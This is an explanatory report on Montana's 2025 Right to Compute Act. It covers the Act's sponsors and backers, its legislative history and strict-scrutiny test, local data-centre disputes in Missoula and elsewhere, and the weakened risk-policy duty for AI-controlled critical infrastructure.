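# Montana's Right to Compute Act: its origins, its legal force and the bills modelled on it

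## Who wanted a right to compute, and why?

Montana's legislature passed the Right to Compute Act in 2025 as Senate Bill 212. The Act allows state and local governments to restrict the lawful private ownership or use of computing tools only if the restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. It also requires operators of some AI-controlled infrastructure to write a risk management policy.

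No state had declared such a right before. The operative sentence, codified in the Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025), refers to the protected tools as "computational resources." The term covers almost anything that processes, stores or transmits information, from laptops and networks to cryptography and machine learning.

The Act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can repeal it by a majority vote in each chamber and the governor's signature. Courts strike down statutes that conflict with the state constitution, which only Montana's voters can amend. SB 212 did not change the constitution. Instead, in the Act's section on intent, *Legislative findings* (2025), the Montana Legislature placed the right within two existing constitutional guarantees, property and free expression. At about the same time, Keith Ammon, a Republican state representative in New Hampshire,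 sought stronger protection by proposing an amendment to that state's constitution.

The phrase "narrowly tailored to a compelling interest" comes from strict scrutiny, the most demanding test courts apply to laws. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Most economic regulation gets the most lenient test, rational basis review, which a law survives if anyone can conceive of a legitimate purpose for it, even one the legislature never had in mind. Suppose a county forbids residents to run more than two servers at home. A judge applying rational basis review could uphold the rule by assuming that the county wanted less noise. Under strict scrutiny, the county would have to prove that server noise is a grave problem and that a plain decibel limit would not solve it.

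Supporters of the Act want limits on AI to face the harder test. *The Right to Compute*, an essay in the newsletter Appleseed AI, opens with a boss who orders staff to write to every sales lead by hand, based only on a hunch that this will make the company stand out. On this view, legislatures should have to produce evidence before they restrict AI. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a market-oriented think tank in Washington, said in Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* that a right to compute "reverses the burden of proof on digital innovators."

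### The sponsor

Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican from Billings, sponsored the bill. He sat in the Montana House for the sessions of 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2019, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker*, and joined the Senate in January 2023. He has also worked as a management consultant, according to Ballotpedia's *Daniel Zolnikov*. He became known for his work on privacy, and he wrote Montana's consumer data privacy law. He does not object to technology regulation as such, since a privacy law restricts what companies may do with their computers.

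The forerunner of SB 212 was SB 178, a bill on cryptocurrency mining that he carried in 2023. Miners run computers around the clock on calculations that secure a digital currency, and they earn coins for it. The machines are loud and use a lot of electricity, so neighbors complain and local governments look for ways to keep them out. The Montana Legislature's *Right to mine digital assets* (2025), the law as it now stands in the state code, bars three of those ways. A city or county may not keep miners out of industrial zones, impose requirements on mining businesses that it does not also impose on data centers, or stop people from mining at home, except through existing noise ordinances. Mining businesses already operating on May 2, 2023 may continue even if the zoning changes.

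SB 212, the 2025 Act, extends the mining law's limits on what governments may do to people who run computers. The mining law lists the rules governments may not make, so a county attorney can read it and know what is off limits. SB 212 instead uses a general test, which it applies to nearly all computing.

"Let's open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way," Zolnikov said in the Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*, contrasting this approach with states that were "basically trying to ban everything." Consistent with that approach, he co-sponsored three House bills on specific harms that session, all from Representative Jill Cohenour, a Democrat from Helena. One dealt with AI in health insurance decisions, one with the use of a person's name, image and likeness, and one with sexually explicit images, real or fabricated.

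Zolnikov also said he wanted Montana to avoid "the trap of supporting big tech versus open (source)." Open-source developers publish their software for others to use and modify, and they often lack the lawyers and compliance staff that large companies have. He worried that broad AI laws would shut out these small developers.

Zolnikov does not want households to bear the financial risk of powering data centers. In an interview with the radio station KMPT, he described a utility that builds a power plant for a server farm. The plant takes 15 years to pay off, but the server farm's operator wants only a five-year plan, and if the server farm leaves, Montana households pay the remaining cost. "Putting the risk on the back of grandma is an unacceptable standard," he said. He proposed that utilities build such plants through a separate subsidiary, so that the utility and the server farm bear the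 risk, or that server farms build their own generation. He has since promised a separate rate class for very large electricity users.

Zolnikov still faced a fight over data centers in 2026. He ran unopposed in the June primary, and paperwork errors kept the Democratic candidate off the November ballot. Two people then entered as write-ins and made data centers central to their campaigns, according to Drew (2026), *Billings area legislative race draws two write-in candidates*. Quantica, a developer, was planning a data center just north of Billings. Elijah Tidswell, a Republican real estate agent, wanted the government to respond to public concern about the project. Cari Olson, a Democrat, wanted a statewide ban and began calling Zolnikov "Data Center Danny." Zolnikov once worked for Broad Reach Power, formerly a holding company for assets that became Quantica. He told Drew that he had worked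 on other energy projects there and would gain nothing personally from the data center.

Zolnikov kept the seat, according to the election-night list in *2026 Montana General Election Results* (Hense, 2026). No other name was on the ballot, so the result was never much in doubt. The size of the protest vote would be more informative, but the Montana Secretary of State leaves write-in votes off the state's results site.

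### The think tank and the campaign

The idea for the bill came only partly from Zolnikov. Pluribus News traced it to the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana that also promotes cryptocurrency and energy development. Kendall Cotton founded and runs the institute, according to a *Scaling Laws* podcast notice (Frazier and Cotton, 2026). The institute's policy director, Tanner Avery, spoke in favor of the bill in the press.

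It is less clear how much of the text the institute wrote. Pluribus News reported that the bill "emerged from" the institute. Boeh (2025), in *Montana Leads the Way on Digital Liberty. Will South Carolina Follow?*, credited it with "a hand in the drafting." Boeh was writing for the Palmetto Promise Institute, an allied think tank with no motive to play down the connection or invent it. Neither account identifies who wrote which clauses. Most likely, the institute brought the proposal and at least some of the wording to a senator who had already passed a smaller law of the same kind. Thierer, the movement's best-known advocate in Washington, said in R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* that he had argued for a "freedom to innovate" for 34 years but was not involved in writing the original bill.

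According to the same article, the American Legislative Exchange Council later produced a nearly identical model bill, a draft law that an advocacy group offers to legislators in many states.

Avery told Pluribus News that the bill was partly a response to the more than 600 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced the year before. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) counted 986 AI bills for the 2025 sessions by the time Montana's governor signed SB 212, though few such bills become law.

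A separate campaign, RightToCompute.ai, supplied much of the movement's language. It describes itself as a grassroots effort run by volunteers, but it has corporate roots. Haltia.AI, a Dubai startup that makes personal AI software, launched the hashtag #RightToCompute in January 2024. The company was "spearheading" the initiative, according to Electronic Specifier's *Haltia.AI advocates for the ‘Right to Compute’*, and drew part of its inspiration from a techno-optimist manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The launch announcement, TechBuzz Ireland's *Haltia.AI Advocates for #RightToCompute* (2024), acknowledged a commercial motive, attributing the company's involvement partly to "the desire to streamline product development."

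The campaign still had ties to AI companies when the Act became law. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Montana Governor Signs Right to Compute Act into Law* (2025), a press release with a Haltia.AI contact at the bottom, credits Haltia.AI and ASIMOV Protocol with the campaign's technical support. ASIMOV Protocol is a consortium of AI and blockchain companies that wants to build a decentralized market for knowledge. Talal Thabet co-founded both backers, and both have a stake in light regulation. That doesn't make the argument for a right to compute wrong, and volunteers may well do the campaign's daily work.

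RightToCompute.ai seems to have mattered more in New Hampshire than in Montana. Ammon told Pluribus News that his amendment came from Steve Cobb, a former New Hampshire resident who had launched a right-to-compute website, drafted a model policy and gone to work for an AI startup in Dubai. In Montana, the reporting suggests that the Frontier Institute had more influence than the website.

### What the backers argued, and what critics answered

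The philosophical argument is based on the idea that a computer is an aid to thinking. RightToCompute.ai describes computers, like the abacus and the slide rule, as an extension of "the human capacity to think." By this reasoning, if people have a right to think, to write down their thoughts and to own the pen, a government that limits their computers limits all three. Avery similarly argued that the use of technology extends rights people already have. The Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, made a similar case when it testified for a bill like Montana's in Ohio, saying that computational freedom is not a privilege for a government to grant. Ammon compared the right to compute to freedom of the press and the right to bear arms.

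The analogy is strong for a person who writes software at home or runs an AI model on a laptop, but it weakens as the user gets larger. Cohenour's insurance bill concerned computers that help decide whether a patient gets care. BlueCross BlueShield of Montana opposed the bill and told the Daily Montanan that it used automation to approve requests, "never to deny" them. Whether or not that is true, a rule about how an insurer handles claims does not stop anyone from thinking, and the patient has interests too. Cobb's own summary of the right, that a person may do something "until you violate somebody else's rights," leaves room for such a rule, and the argument is then about who has to prove the violation and when.

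Skeptics have also asked what harm the Act was meant to remedy. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Montana passes Right to Compute act (2025)* observed that a "right to" law usually comes with a story of past injustice, and wondered what any Montanan had suffered for using a computer. Backers answer that the danger lies ahead. In the preamble to the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), lawmakers objected to "far-reaching restrictions" that federal and state governments increasingly propose. A law can reasonably be preventive, but the case for this one depends on how likely the feared restrictions are.

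Backers of a right to compute most fear licensing requirements and compute thresholds. A compute threshold places legal duties on developers who use more than a set amount of calculation to train an AI model. The James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank, pointed to the threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and warned that such rules let agencies decide "who may access computational power." A right to compute is meant to prevent that. The institute also compared the order to China's controls on internet access.

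The example has two problems. The order required developers of the very largest models to report to the federal government, but it did not require anyone to get a license. (The institute also said the order's thresholds were modeled on the European Union's AI Act, but Biden signed the order in October 2023, before European negotiators had settled on theirs.) More importantly, a Montana statute cannot bind the federal government, so the order would have applied in Montana even if SB 212 had been in force in 2023. The Act can block only a state or local version of such a rule. There was more reason to fear a state rule, because California's legislature had passed a safety bill for powerful AI models in 2024, and only Governor Gavin Newsom's veto stopped it. Cobb named that bill as a particular concern.

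Eric Gastfriend, executive director of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI rules, called the concept "deeply out of touch." He cited polls in which the public overwhelmingly favored some rules for AI, and he warned against a repeat of social media, where lawmakers acted too late or not at all. The polls don't quite rebut the case for a right, since a right is meant to hold against majorities. His warning about delay is a stronger objection, because evidence of harm from a new technology tends to appear after the harm, so a government that must prove its case first will often act too late. Thierer's presumption of innocence is attractive for a hobbyist, but much less so for a system that could hurt many people at once.

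Supporters also argued that a right to compute would protect small companies. Avery told Pluribus News that duties on AI developers and on deployers, the businesses that use AI systems, could stifle startups and open-source models. An audit or impact assessment costs about the same whether a company has ten employees or ten thousand, so a large firm can absorb a cost that makes a small one give up. "We don't want three giant companies controlling the whole space," Ammon said. Boeh likewise accused governments of picking winners among "the bigs."

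Critics reply that large companies gain the most from a right to compute. The Act doesn't limit the right to small users, so those who own the most computing equipment have the most to protect. While the bill was still in the Senate, the Daily Montanan noted that it did nothing to discourage a big AI company from setting up in Montana. Olson made a similar complaint in 2026, when she told Drew that politicians were "putting corporations over us."

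Whether the small-developer argument holds depends on which regulation the Act displaces. The backers are right that a law requiring paperwork from every business with an AI hiring tool falls hardest on small firms. But California's vetoed bill was aimed chiefly at models that cost more than $100 million to train, which small startups weren't going to build. Blocking compute thresholds like that one mostly protects the giants that Ammon worried about. The backers cite both kinds of law as examples, often together, but their argument about small developers applies only to the first.

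Supporters also made an economic case for such laws. The Frontier Institute predicted, in a statement quoted in the Hacker News thread, that the bill would help make Montana "a world-class destination for AI and Data Center investment." Boeh told South Carolina that a similar law would show the state was open for digital business. Zolnikov described data as an export, telling Drew that data centers let Montana sell a finished product and not just electricity.

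This argument fits poorly with the one about hobbyists and startups, since a data center is computing on a very different scale. It is also open to the objection that the people who invest in a data center are not the ones who live with it. Residents near a site worry about their water and their power bills. Zolnikov acknowledges these worries and says Montana's water rights and the new rate class can address them. But a company choosing a site looks for cheap power, land and low taxes, and the Act provides none of these. At most, it offers some protection if a county changes its mind about a project, and the county's residents may want it to.

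### How the bill passed

For two months, hardly anyone in the legislature voted against SB 212. Zolnikov introduced the bill on January 24, 2025, and the Senate's energy and technology committee heard it on January 30 and passed an amended version on February 25. By then it had lost its most demanding safety provision. The title of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) replaces "shutdown capabilities" for AI-controlled infrastructure with "a risk management policy". *2025 Capitol Tracker*, by Olness and Dietrich, lists the votes that followed.

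| Date (2025) | Stage | For | Against | Democrats in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Senate, final reading | 50 | 0 | 18 of 18 |
| March 21 | House Business and Labor Committee | 20 | 0 | 8 of 8 |
| March 27 | House, second reading | 61 | 39 | 3 of 42 |
| March 28 | House, final reading | 61 | 38 | 3 of 41 voting |

The bill lost most of its Democratic support in the House in the last week of March. All eight Democrats on the committee backed it on a Friday, but only three Democrats in the whole House did the following Thursday, so at least five of the eight had changed sides. Republicans backed it unanimously both times, with all 58 voting yes on the floor.

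The tracker doesn't record why House Democrats opposed the bill, so their motive remains a guess. The loss of the shutdown requirement is a weak explanation. The Daily Montanan was already describing the infrastructure clause as a risk-policy requirement when the bill was one vote from Senate passage, and all 18 Senate Democrats then voted for the bill. The House committee seems to have left the text unchanged, since the tracker shows the bill going from the House to the governor with no further Senate vote. House Democrats therefore apparently opposed the same text that their Senate colleagues had approved. They may have read the general test more closely, heard from opponents who had missed the earlier hearings, or followed their leaders.

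Governor Greg Gianforte, a Republican, signed the bill on April 16, 2025. The Haltia.AI press release dates the signing to April 17, possibly because the state assigned the new law its chapter number that day. In a statement carried by Western Montana News, Zolnikov spoke of governments that try to "gain state control over modern technologies" and said Montana was "protecting freedom and restraining the government."

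## What does the Act stop governments from doing?

The Act sets a test for government actions that restrict private ownership or use of computational resources for "lawful purposes," but it doesn't forbid any particular rule. Its force depends on which rules are subject to the test and how hard the test is to pass. The Montana Legislature codified the operative sentence as section 2-10-204, and each part of that sentence affects how far the right reaches.

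### Which rules have to pass the test

Almost any rule about a machine that handles information could count as a restriction under the Act. The Montana Legislature included analog tools and infrastructure among computational resources, so the definition, read literally, covers slide rules and filing cabinets. Even an everyday rule such as a city's ban on texting while driving restricts the use of a phone, so the city would have to defend the ban under the Act, though it should be able to do so easily.

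The limit applies to every level and branch of state and local government, including the legislature, state agencies, counties, cities and towns. It does not bind private parties, so an employer can still forbid staff to use a chatbot, and a landlord can still refuse to house a rack of servers. The Act also does not alter federal law or the law on patents, copyright, trademarks and trade secrets, so a court can still order a company to stop running software it copied.

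The Act defines a government action as a law, ordinance, regulation, rule, policy, condition, test, permit or administrative practice that restricts the "common or intended use" of a computational resource by its owner or the owner's invitees. A county that declines to give a data center a tax break doesn't need a compelling reason, because it isn't restricting anyone's use of a computational resource.

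The Act does not define "lawful purposes," and the phrase could narrow the right considerably. If a city could make running a home server an unlawful purpose just by banning it, the Act would protect nothing, because any ban would place its target outside the Act. Judges tend to avoid readings that leave a statute without effect, so a court would more likely ask whether the purpose was lawful apart from the rule being challenged. Under that reading, the Act does not protect someone who uses a computer for fraud, but the owner of a home server can demand that the city justify its ban.

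The operative sentence also contains an ambiguous clause, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression." It may mean that any restriction on computing infringes those rights, or it may limit the sentence to restrictions that do infringe them. On the second reading, a challenger would first have to prove a violation of constitutional rights, and the Act would add very little to the constitution. The grammar doesn't settle which reading is right, but the section on legislative intent supports the first, broader one, since it applies the same test to "any restrictions" on private computing and omits the clause.

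### What counts as a compelling reason

Legislators defined a compelling government interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means cannot achieve. They gave four examples:

- making sure that critical infrastructure under an AI system's control has a risk management policy
- addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content and knows what it is
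- preventing or abating common law nuisances from the physical infrastructure of data centers

The list is open-ended, so a government may offer other interests, but a listed one is easier to establish. The deepfake example requires "actual knowledge," so if the state wrote a rule for websites that host fakes unknowingly, it would have to persuade a judge that the rule served some other interest of the highest order. A rule that serves a listed interest must still be necessary and narrowly tailored. For example, a city that banned all chatbots to stop fraud, which is a listed interest, would surely lose in court.

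Zolnikov's original bill accepted fewer reasons for restricting computing, because it required a compelling interest "in public health or safety." Legislators removed that phrase from the section on intent, the operative sentence and the definition, which gives governments more room to regulate. The state would have struggled to defend a rule against discrimination by AI hiring tools as a health or safety measure, but it can now argue that the rule protects the public. The change also resolved an inconsistency, since fraud was on the list from the start even though it mostly harms people's finances.

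Legislators also struck the word "fee" from the definition of government action. A county could charge data centers a high permit fee and argue that the test doesn't apply. A developer might answer that a fee high enough to stop a project is a "condition," which is still in the definition. But the deletion helps the county, because courts can consider what a legislature took out.

### Does the Act bind the legislature?

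Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, argued in *The Right to Compute* that the Act makes lawmakers research a restriction before they pass it. He expects most AI laws in the other 49 states to face only rational basis review, which gives legislators little reason to gather evidence. They may even have a reason not to, since a detailed record invites closer scrutiny. Montana's lawmakers, by contrast, must identify a compelling objective, show that they considered less intrusive ways to reach it, and demonstrate that the restriction is necessary. Frazier thinks AI merits this treatment because people increasingly use it to express themselves, do research and start businesses.

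Courts in any state can already apply tougher review under the First Amendment to a law that restricts speech, so the contrast between Montana and other states is slightly exaggerated. The Act matters more for zoning, permits and other rules that have little to do with expression.

A bigger problem is that Frazier's argument is mainly about the legislature, the body the Act constrains least. SB 212 is an ordinary statute. If the 2027 legislature banned large data centers statewide, the ban would conflict with the Act, and when courts cannot reconcile two statutes, they generally follow the later and more specific one. Legislators could also leave the Act in place and add a sentence declaring the ban narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, or make the activity unlawful so that it no longer served a "lawful purpose."

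Defenders of the Act can reply that the constitution itself limits later legislatures. In the section on intent, the legislature found that Montana's constitutional guarantees of property and free expression "embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technology. But courts decide what the constitution means, and a judge may or may not find the legislature's opinion persuasive. If the judge agrees with it, the constitution already protected computing before 2025, and the plaintiff could win without the Act. New Hampshire's proposed constitutional amendment would avoid this difficulty.

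So the duty to show evidence mostly binds state agencies and local governments, which must obey state statutes and cannot repeal them. (A similar bill in Ohio has a clause that names only those bodies.) Legislators can cite the duty against each other's bills, but a majority is free to disregard it.

### Who can enforce it?

The Act sets no penalty for a government that violates it, assigns no agency to enforce it and doesn't expressly allow anyone to sue. Someone harmed by a city rule can still usually ask a court to declare that the rule conflicts with state law, and someone fined by the city can raise the conflict as a defense. But the Act doesn't entitle winners to recover their legal costs, so a hobbyist with a grievance about a home server would need savings or a sympathetic legal group.

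The Act's place in the state code seems at first to fill this gap. Legislators put it in Title 2, chapter 10, which concerns state agency actions that affect private property, and instructed that the chapter's provisions apply to it. The chapter's first part is the Private Property Assessment Act of 1995, which was meant to make state agencies assess whether a proposed action might take or damage private property, according to the Montana Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guidelines* (2011). If an agency skips the assessment, the owner can sue to invalidate the action and recover attorney fees, under the Montana Code Annotated's *Suit to invalidate state agency action* (2025).

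Hardly any of this helps computer owners. The Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) limit the 1995 law to state executive agencies, not counties or cities, and to real property such as land and water rights, not laptops or servers. The agency's action must also concern land, water or some other environmental matter. A data center company could sue if a state agency denied it an environmental permit without doing the assessment, but it could have done so before 2025. The case would be about the missing assessment, so the court would not have to decide whether the agency's reason was compelling. A plaintiff's lawyer might argue that the instruction to apply the whole chapter must add something more, but the definitions make that argument hard to win.

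### A worked example: Missoula County's moratorium

On July 9, 2026, Missoula County's commissioners voted unanimously to pause new and expanding data centers for up to a year. Fairbanks reported in *Missoula County Adopts Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers* that the pause covers the whole county except the city of Missoula. All 30 members of the public who spoke supported the pause. Krambu, an Idaho company, had applied to build an AI data center at an old mill site in Bonner, but the landowner withdrew support for the project that week.

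The county used a power called interim zoning. According to Missoula County (2026), commissioners may use it only to address an emergency involving public health, safety, morals or general welfare, and the county must then begin a study within 30 working days to verify that the emergency exists.

Is the moratorium a government action? Yes. A county is a government entity, and interim zoning is a form of regulation.

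It is less obvious whether the pause restricts an owner's use of computational resources. The county could argue that the pause regulates land and takes away nobody's computer. The county had no data centers or cryptocurrency mines at the time (Kidston, *Missoula County to consider temporary ban on new data centers*), so the pause interrupted nobody's computing. But a developer would have the better argument, because the Act's definition of computational resources includes infrastructure. Legislators would also be unlikely to have listed data center nuisances as a reason for restrictions if they thought data centers fell outside the Act.

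The nuisance interest covers part of what worried the county. A common law nuisance is, roughly, an activity that unreasonably interferes with neighbors' enjoyment of their land or with the health and comfort of the public. The county's resolution, quoted in *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation* (Drew, 2026), lists noise and vibration, heat, air quality, water and energy use. Constant noise and generator fumes are standard examples of nuisances. Since the Act allows actions that "prevent" nuisances, the county need not wait for a data center to open and cause one.

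However, Karen Hughes, the county's planning director, said the emergency was mainly about energy and water consumption. Heavy use of electricity isn't a nuisance in the usual sense, so the county would have to rely on the open-ended part of the definition and argue that it was protecting the public in some other way. That should be easy to argue for an aquifer that people drink from, but harder for demand on the power grid, where the county would need evidence of how a data center would affect other customers.

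The county's weakest point is narrow tailoring. The moratorium applies to every data center, whatever its size, cooling system or power source. The county also had a milder alternative in its 2021 rules, which already confined data centers to industrial zones, required a special exception next to residential areas and made operators supply new renewable energy. Commissioner Josh Slotnick said this zoning had prevented the Bonner project from going up immediately. A developer's lawyer could quote that as evidence that the county didn't need a moratorium.

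The Act requires restrictions to be "demonstrably" necessary, but state law on interim zoning lets a county act first and verify the emergency afterwards. A county that pauses construction to find out whether it has an emergency has little evidence yet that the pause is necessary. On the other hand, a short pause may be the least restrictive way to find out, and the commissioners can extend this one only once, for a second year, after another hearing.

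The moratorium would probably survive a challenge, mainly because it is temporary, but a permanent ban on the same grounds probably would not. John Hart, a civil attorney for the county, told residents that the county had no authority to impose a permanent ban anyway.

The Act doesn't seem to have played a part in the July debate. Hughes had told Kidston beforehand that she wasn't aware of any state regulation that would limit the county's power to tighten its rules. In November the commissioners accepted the county's study and told staff to draft new zoning regulations, according to Fairbanks (2026), in *Missoula County moves forward with data center regulations*. The county won't be able to defend the new regulations as temporary, but it will have a study to support them, which is the kind of preparation Frazier wanted governments to do.

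### The first lawsuit, and the fights without one

The city of Missoula faces what appears to be the first lawsuit under the Act. Its new zoning code allows data centers only in heavy industrial areas, and the city has designated no such areas. In October 2026 the city council broadened its definition of a data center to close what staff called a "loophole" (Weiss, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*).

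CubCloud AI, a company founded in Missoula, sued the city on November 4. It argues that the rules keep it from expanding, serve no compelling interest and are not narrowly tailored, according to *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions* (Fairbanks, 2026). The Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank in Arizona, represents CubCloud through the Big Sky Legal Project. The project's page is on the website of the Frontier Institute, the think tank that promoted SB 212.

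CubCloud's case looks stronger than a developer's case against the county would be, because the city's rule has no end date and affects a company already in business. Dave Roland of the Goldwater Institute said the city had singled out data centers as "the wrong type of business," and that a rule narrowly aimed at noise, light or pollution would not have applied to CubCloud. If CubCloud's operation is quiet and clean, the city will struggle to call it a nuisance. The city can answer that its rule is not a complete ban, because a company may apply for rezoning, though the planning commission and the council would both have to approve. No ruling has been reported. A decision could also clarify whether a company can sue under the Act at all.

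Local officials elsewhere have become cautious without waiting for a court ruling. In Yellowstone County, Quantica plans to build a 5,000-acre data center near Broadview. "We don't know what we have the power to do," Mark Morse, who chairs the county commission, said in Vanderby (2026), *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*. This caution may be the Act's largest effect so far, because a commission that doubts its authority may never write a rule that a court might have upheld.

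Yellowstone County residents tried to require approval from two-thirds of voters for any data center. The county's lawyers objected on other grounds, citing *Treasure County v. Edlund*, in which the Montana Supreme Court ruled that a citizens' initiative on wind farms exceeded counties' zoning authority. The data center initiative then failed over a signature deadline. Organizers next proposed making the county disclose its employees' communications with the data center industry, and the county sued over that too (Tollefson, 2026, *Yellowstone County sues over initiative aimed at Quantica data center*). The Act should have little bearing on the disclosure proposal, which would not restrict anyone's computing.

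In Butte-Silver Bow, a combined city and county, a group called 406 People First proposed that no data center could be built or expanded without voters' approval. That fight also went to court, over the deadline for collecting signatures. The election administrator first told the group it was August 14, 2026, then said it had been July 13. *Citizens group gets temporary reprieve in Butte-Silver Bow data center lawsuit* (Drew, 2026) reported that a judge temporarily barred officials from throwing the signatures out. The Act played no part in the reported arguments. But it would be a serious obstacle if such a measure became law, because voters can reject a project for any reason or none, and it is hard to see how the requirement could be narrowly tailored.

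### The 2027 session

As of August 2026, the Montana Legislature's list of early bill draft requests for 2027 had 13 titles about data centers, from six legislators. They deal with water, taxes, transparency and the cost to other electricity customers, among other things. None of the titles mentions the Right to Compute Act, and none of Zolnikov's requests is about data centers.

The sharpest conflict with the Act would come from a statewide ban on large data centers, which Ellie Boldman, a Democratic senator from Missoula, wants to pass. "I'm not interested in compromise," Boldman wrote in *Montana Should Be the First State to Ban Data Centers*. If the ban passed, it would prevail over the Act because it would be the later statute. The legislature could instead override local limits on data centers, much as it did for cryptocurrency miners in 2023. Slotnick, the Missoula County commissioner,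 told residents to expect a fight in Helena, where he said the legislature has "a proud tradition of undoing what Missoula County has done."

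## What must operators of AI-controlled infrastructure do?

Most of the Act restrains governments, but section 4 requires operators to have a risk management policy if they let certain AI systems run a dam, a power plant or other critical infrastructure. The bill that Zolnikov introduced would have required much more of them.

### How the shutdown requirement disappeared

As introduced in the Montana Legislature, the bill required a deployer to be able to disable the AI system's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time." Before a full shutdown, the deployer had to consider what it might disrupt, since switching off software that balances a power grid could cause a blackout. The deployer also needed a plan for running the facility without the AI, and had to test and review that plan every year.

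| | Introduced bill | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Any that control a critical infrastructure facility, even in part | Only "critical" ones |
| Ability to return to human control | Yes | No |
| Plan for operating without the AI | Yes | No |
| Risk management policy | Implement, test and review yearly | Develop after deployment |
| Outside frameworks to consider | None | NIST, ISO or another recognized one |
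| Federal plan is enough | No | Yes |
| Deadline for the policy, filing with the state, penalty | None | None |

The amendment published by the Montana Legislature lists Zolnikov himself as the requester. The Senate committee approved the amended bill 13 to 0 in February, according to LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025).

It is less clear why Zolnikov wanted this change. The amendment doesn't include a reason, and he doesn't seem to have given one publicly. He may have thought the original duty was too broad, since it would have applied even to a program that only adjusts the speed of a few pumps to save electricity. A yearly test of running the plant without that program might cost more than the program saves. That would be a reason to exempt minor systems, which the amendment also did, but it doesn't explain why the operator of a major system no longer needs a way to turn it off.

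The amendment also changed the Act's list of compelling government interests. The introduced bill listed ensuring that people could shut down the AI and retake control of the facility. The enacted list mentions only a risk management policy. If a state agency tried to require a shutdown switch, it could still argue that the switch serves a compelling interest, which should be easy to show for a dam above a town. An operator could reply that legislators had considered a shutdown requirement and chosen a written policy as the less restrictive means.

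### What the policy has to contain

The Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) sets out the duty in two sentences. The deployer's policy must be "reasonable" and must consider the guidance and standards in a recognized framework. The deployer can choose the AI risk management framework from NIST (the US standards agency), an international standard, or another nationally or internationally recognized framework.

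The code cites the international standard as "ISO/IEC 4200," apparently a typing error for ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organization should manage its AI systems. The error was already in the committee amendment. It has little practical effect, because ISO/IEC 42001 would qualify as a recognized framework anyway.

A deployer has to consider a framework but doesn't have to follow it. NIST's framework advises organizations to have ways to disengage or deactivate AI systems that don't perform as intended. A dam operator could read that advice, reject it and still have considered it. The word "reasonable" gives the clause some force, since a dam policy that ignored possible software failure would be hard to call reasonable. But the operator doesn't have to file the policy with anyone, and no agency has the job of asking for it. The policy seems most likely to matter after an accident,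 when injured people could sue and use a missing or careless policy as evidence of negligence.

The timing is also lax, because the deployer writes the policy "after deploying the system," with no deadline. An operator could run a power plant with AI for months before anyone assesses the risks in writing. The Act also requires the deployer only to "develop" the policy, whereas the introduced bill used the word "implement."

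The rule on federal plans may weaken the duty further. "A plan prepared under federal requirements" counts as compliance, but the sentence doesn't require the plan to cover AI. Federal regulators already require emergency plans for many hydroelectric dams, and an operator could argue that such a plan is enough, even if it was written without AI control in mind. A court would probably expect the plan to address the AI, since the sentence appears in a section on AI risk.

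### Which facilities and systems the duty covers

The Act takes its definition of a critical infrastructure facility from section 82-1-601, part of a law against trespass and sabotage. The Montana Code Annotated lists 22 kinds of facility there, including:

- power plants, substations and transmission lines
- water treatment plants, pump stations and regulated dams
- refineries, pipelines and gas storage
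- railroad tracks, trucking terminals and ports
- broadband and wireless networks
- prisons and military installations

The list sets no minimum size for facilities, so it covers a small trucking terminal as well as a refinery. Hospitals and data centers aren't on it.

The Montana Legislature's *HB 257* (2025), from the same session, broadened the list. Most facilities had previously counted only if they were fenced or had a sign forbidding entry. That condition makes sense in a trespass law but has little to do with whether a facility needs an AI policy. The bill removed the condition from the main list and added broadband.

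The duty applies only if "critical artificial intelligence" controls the facility in whole or in part. The Montana Code Annotated defines this as an AI system "designed and deployed to make" a consequential decision, or one that is a substantial factor in making it. The Act never defines "consequential decision," so it is hard to tell which AI systems count. MultiState noted the gap soon after the governor signed the bill, and called the duty "a pretty narrow safety requirement."

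The Act's exclusions narrow the definition further. A system isn't critical if its intended job is to perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of something a person has already done, prepare for an assessment relevant to a consequential decision, or detect decision-making patterns or departures from them. The Act also excludes a long list of technologies, such as spreadsheets, spam filters, databases, cybersecurity tools and search engines. Another exclusion, which covers most commercial chatbots, is for technology that communicates in natural language to inform users, make recommendations, answer questions or generate other content, as long as an acceptable use policy prohibits unlawful content.

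### Wording from a law about jobs and loans

The definition makes more sense in the kind of law it came from. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was meant to stop AI systems from discriminating against consumers. It defined the "high-risk" systems it regulated in almost the same words that Montana later used for "critical" ones. But it also defined a consequential decision as one that significantly affects whether, or on what terms, a consumer gets education, a job, a loan, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal help. That list doesn't include opening a dam gate, and the closest it comes to infrastructure would be something like a city utility's decision to cut off a household's water.

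Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed a related bill, Virginia's House Bill 2094, in March 2025. MultiState's *AI Policy Defined* describes the Virginia and Connecticut proposals as using Colorado's formula of decisions "affecting a consumer." Colorado replaced its own law in May 2026, but the replacement still applies the term to decisions about employment, health care and housing, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

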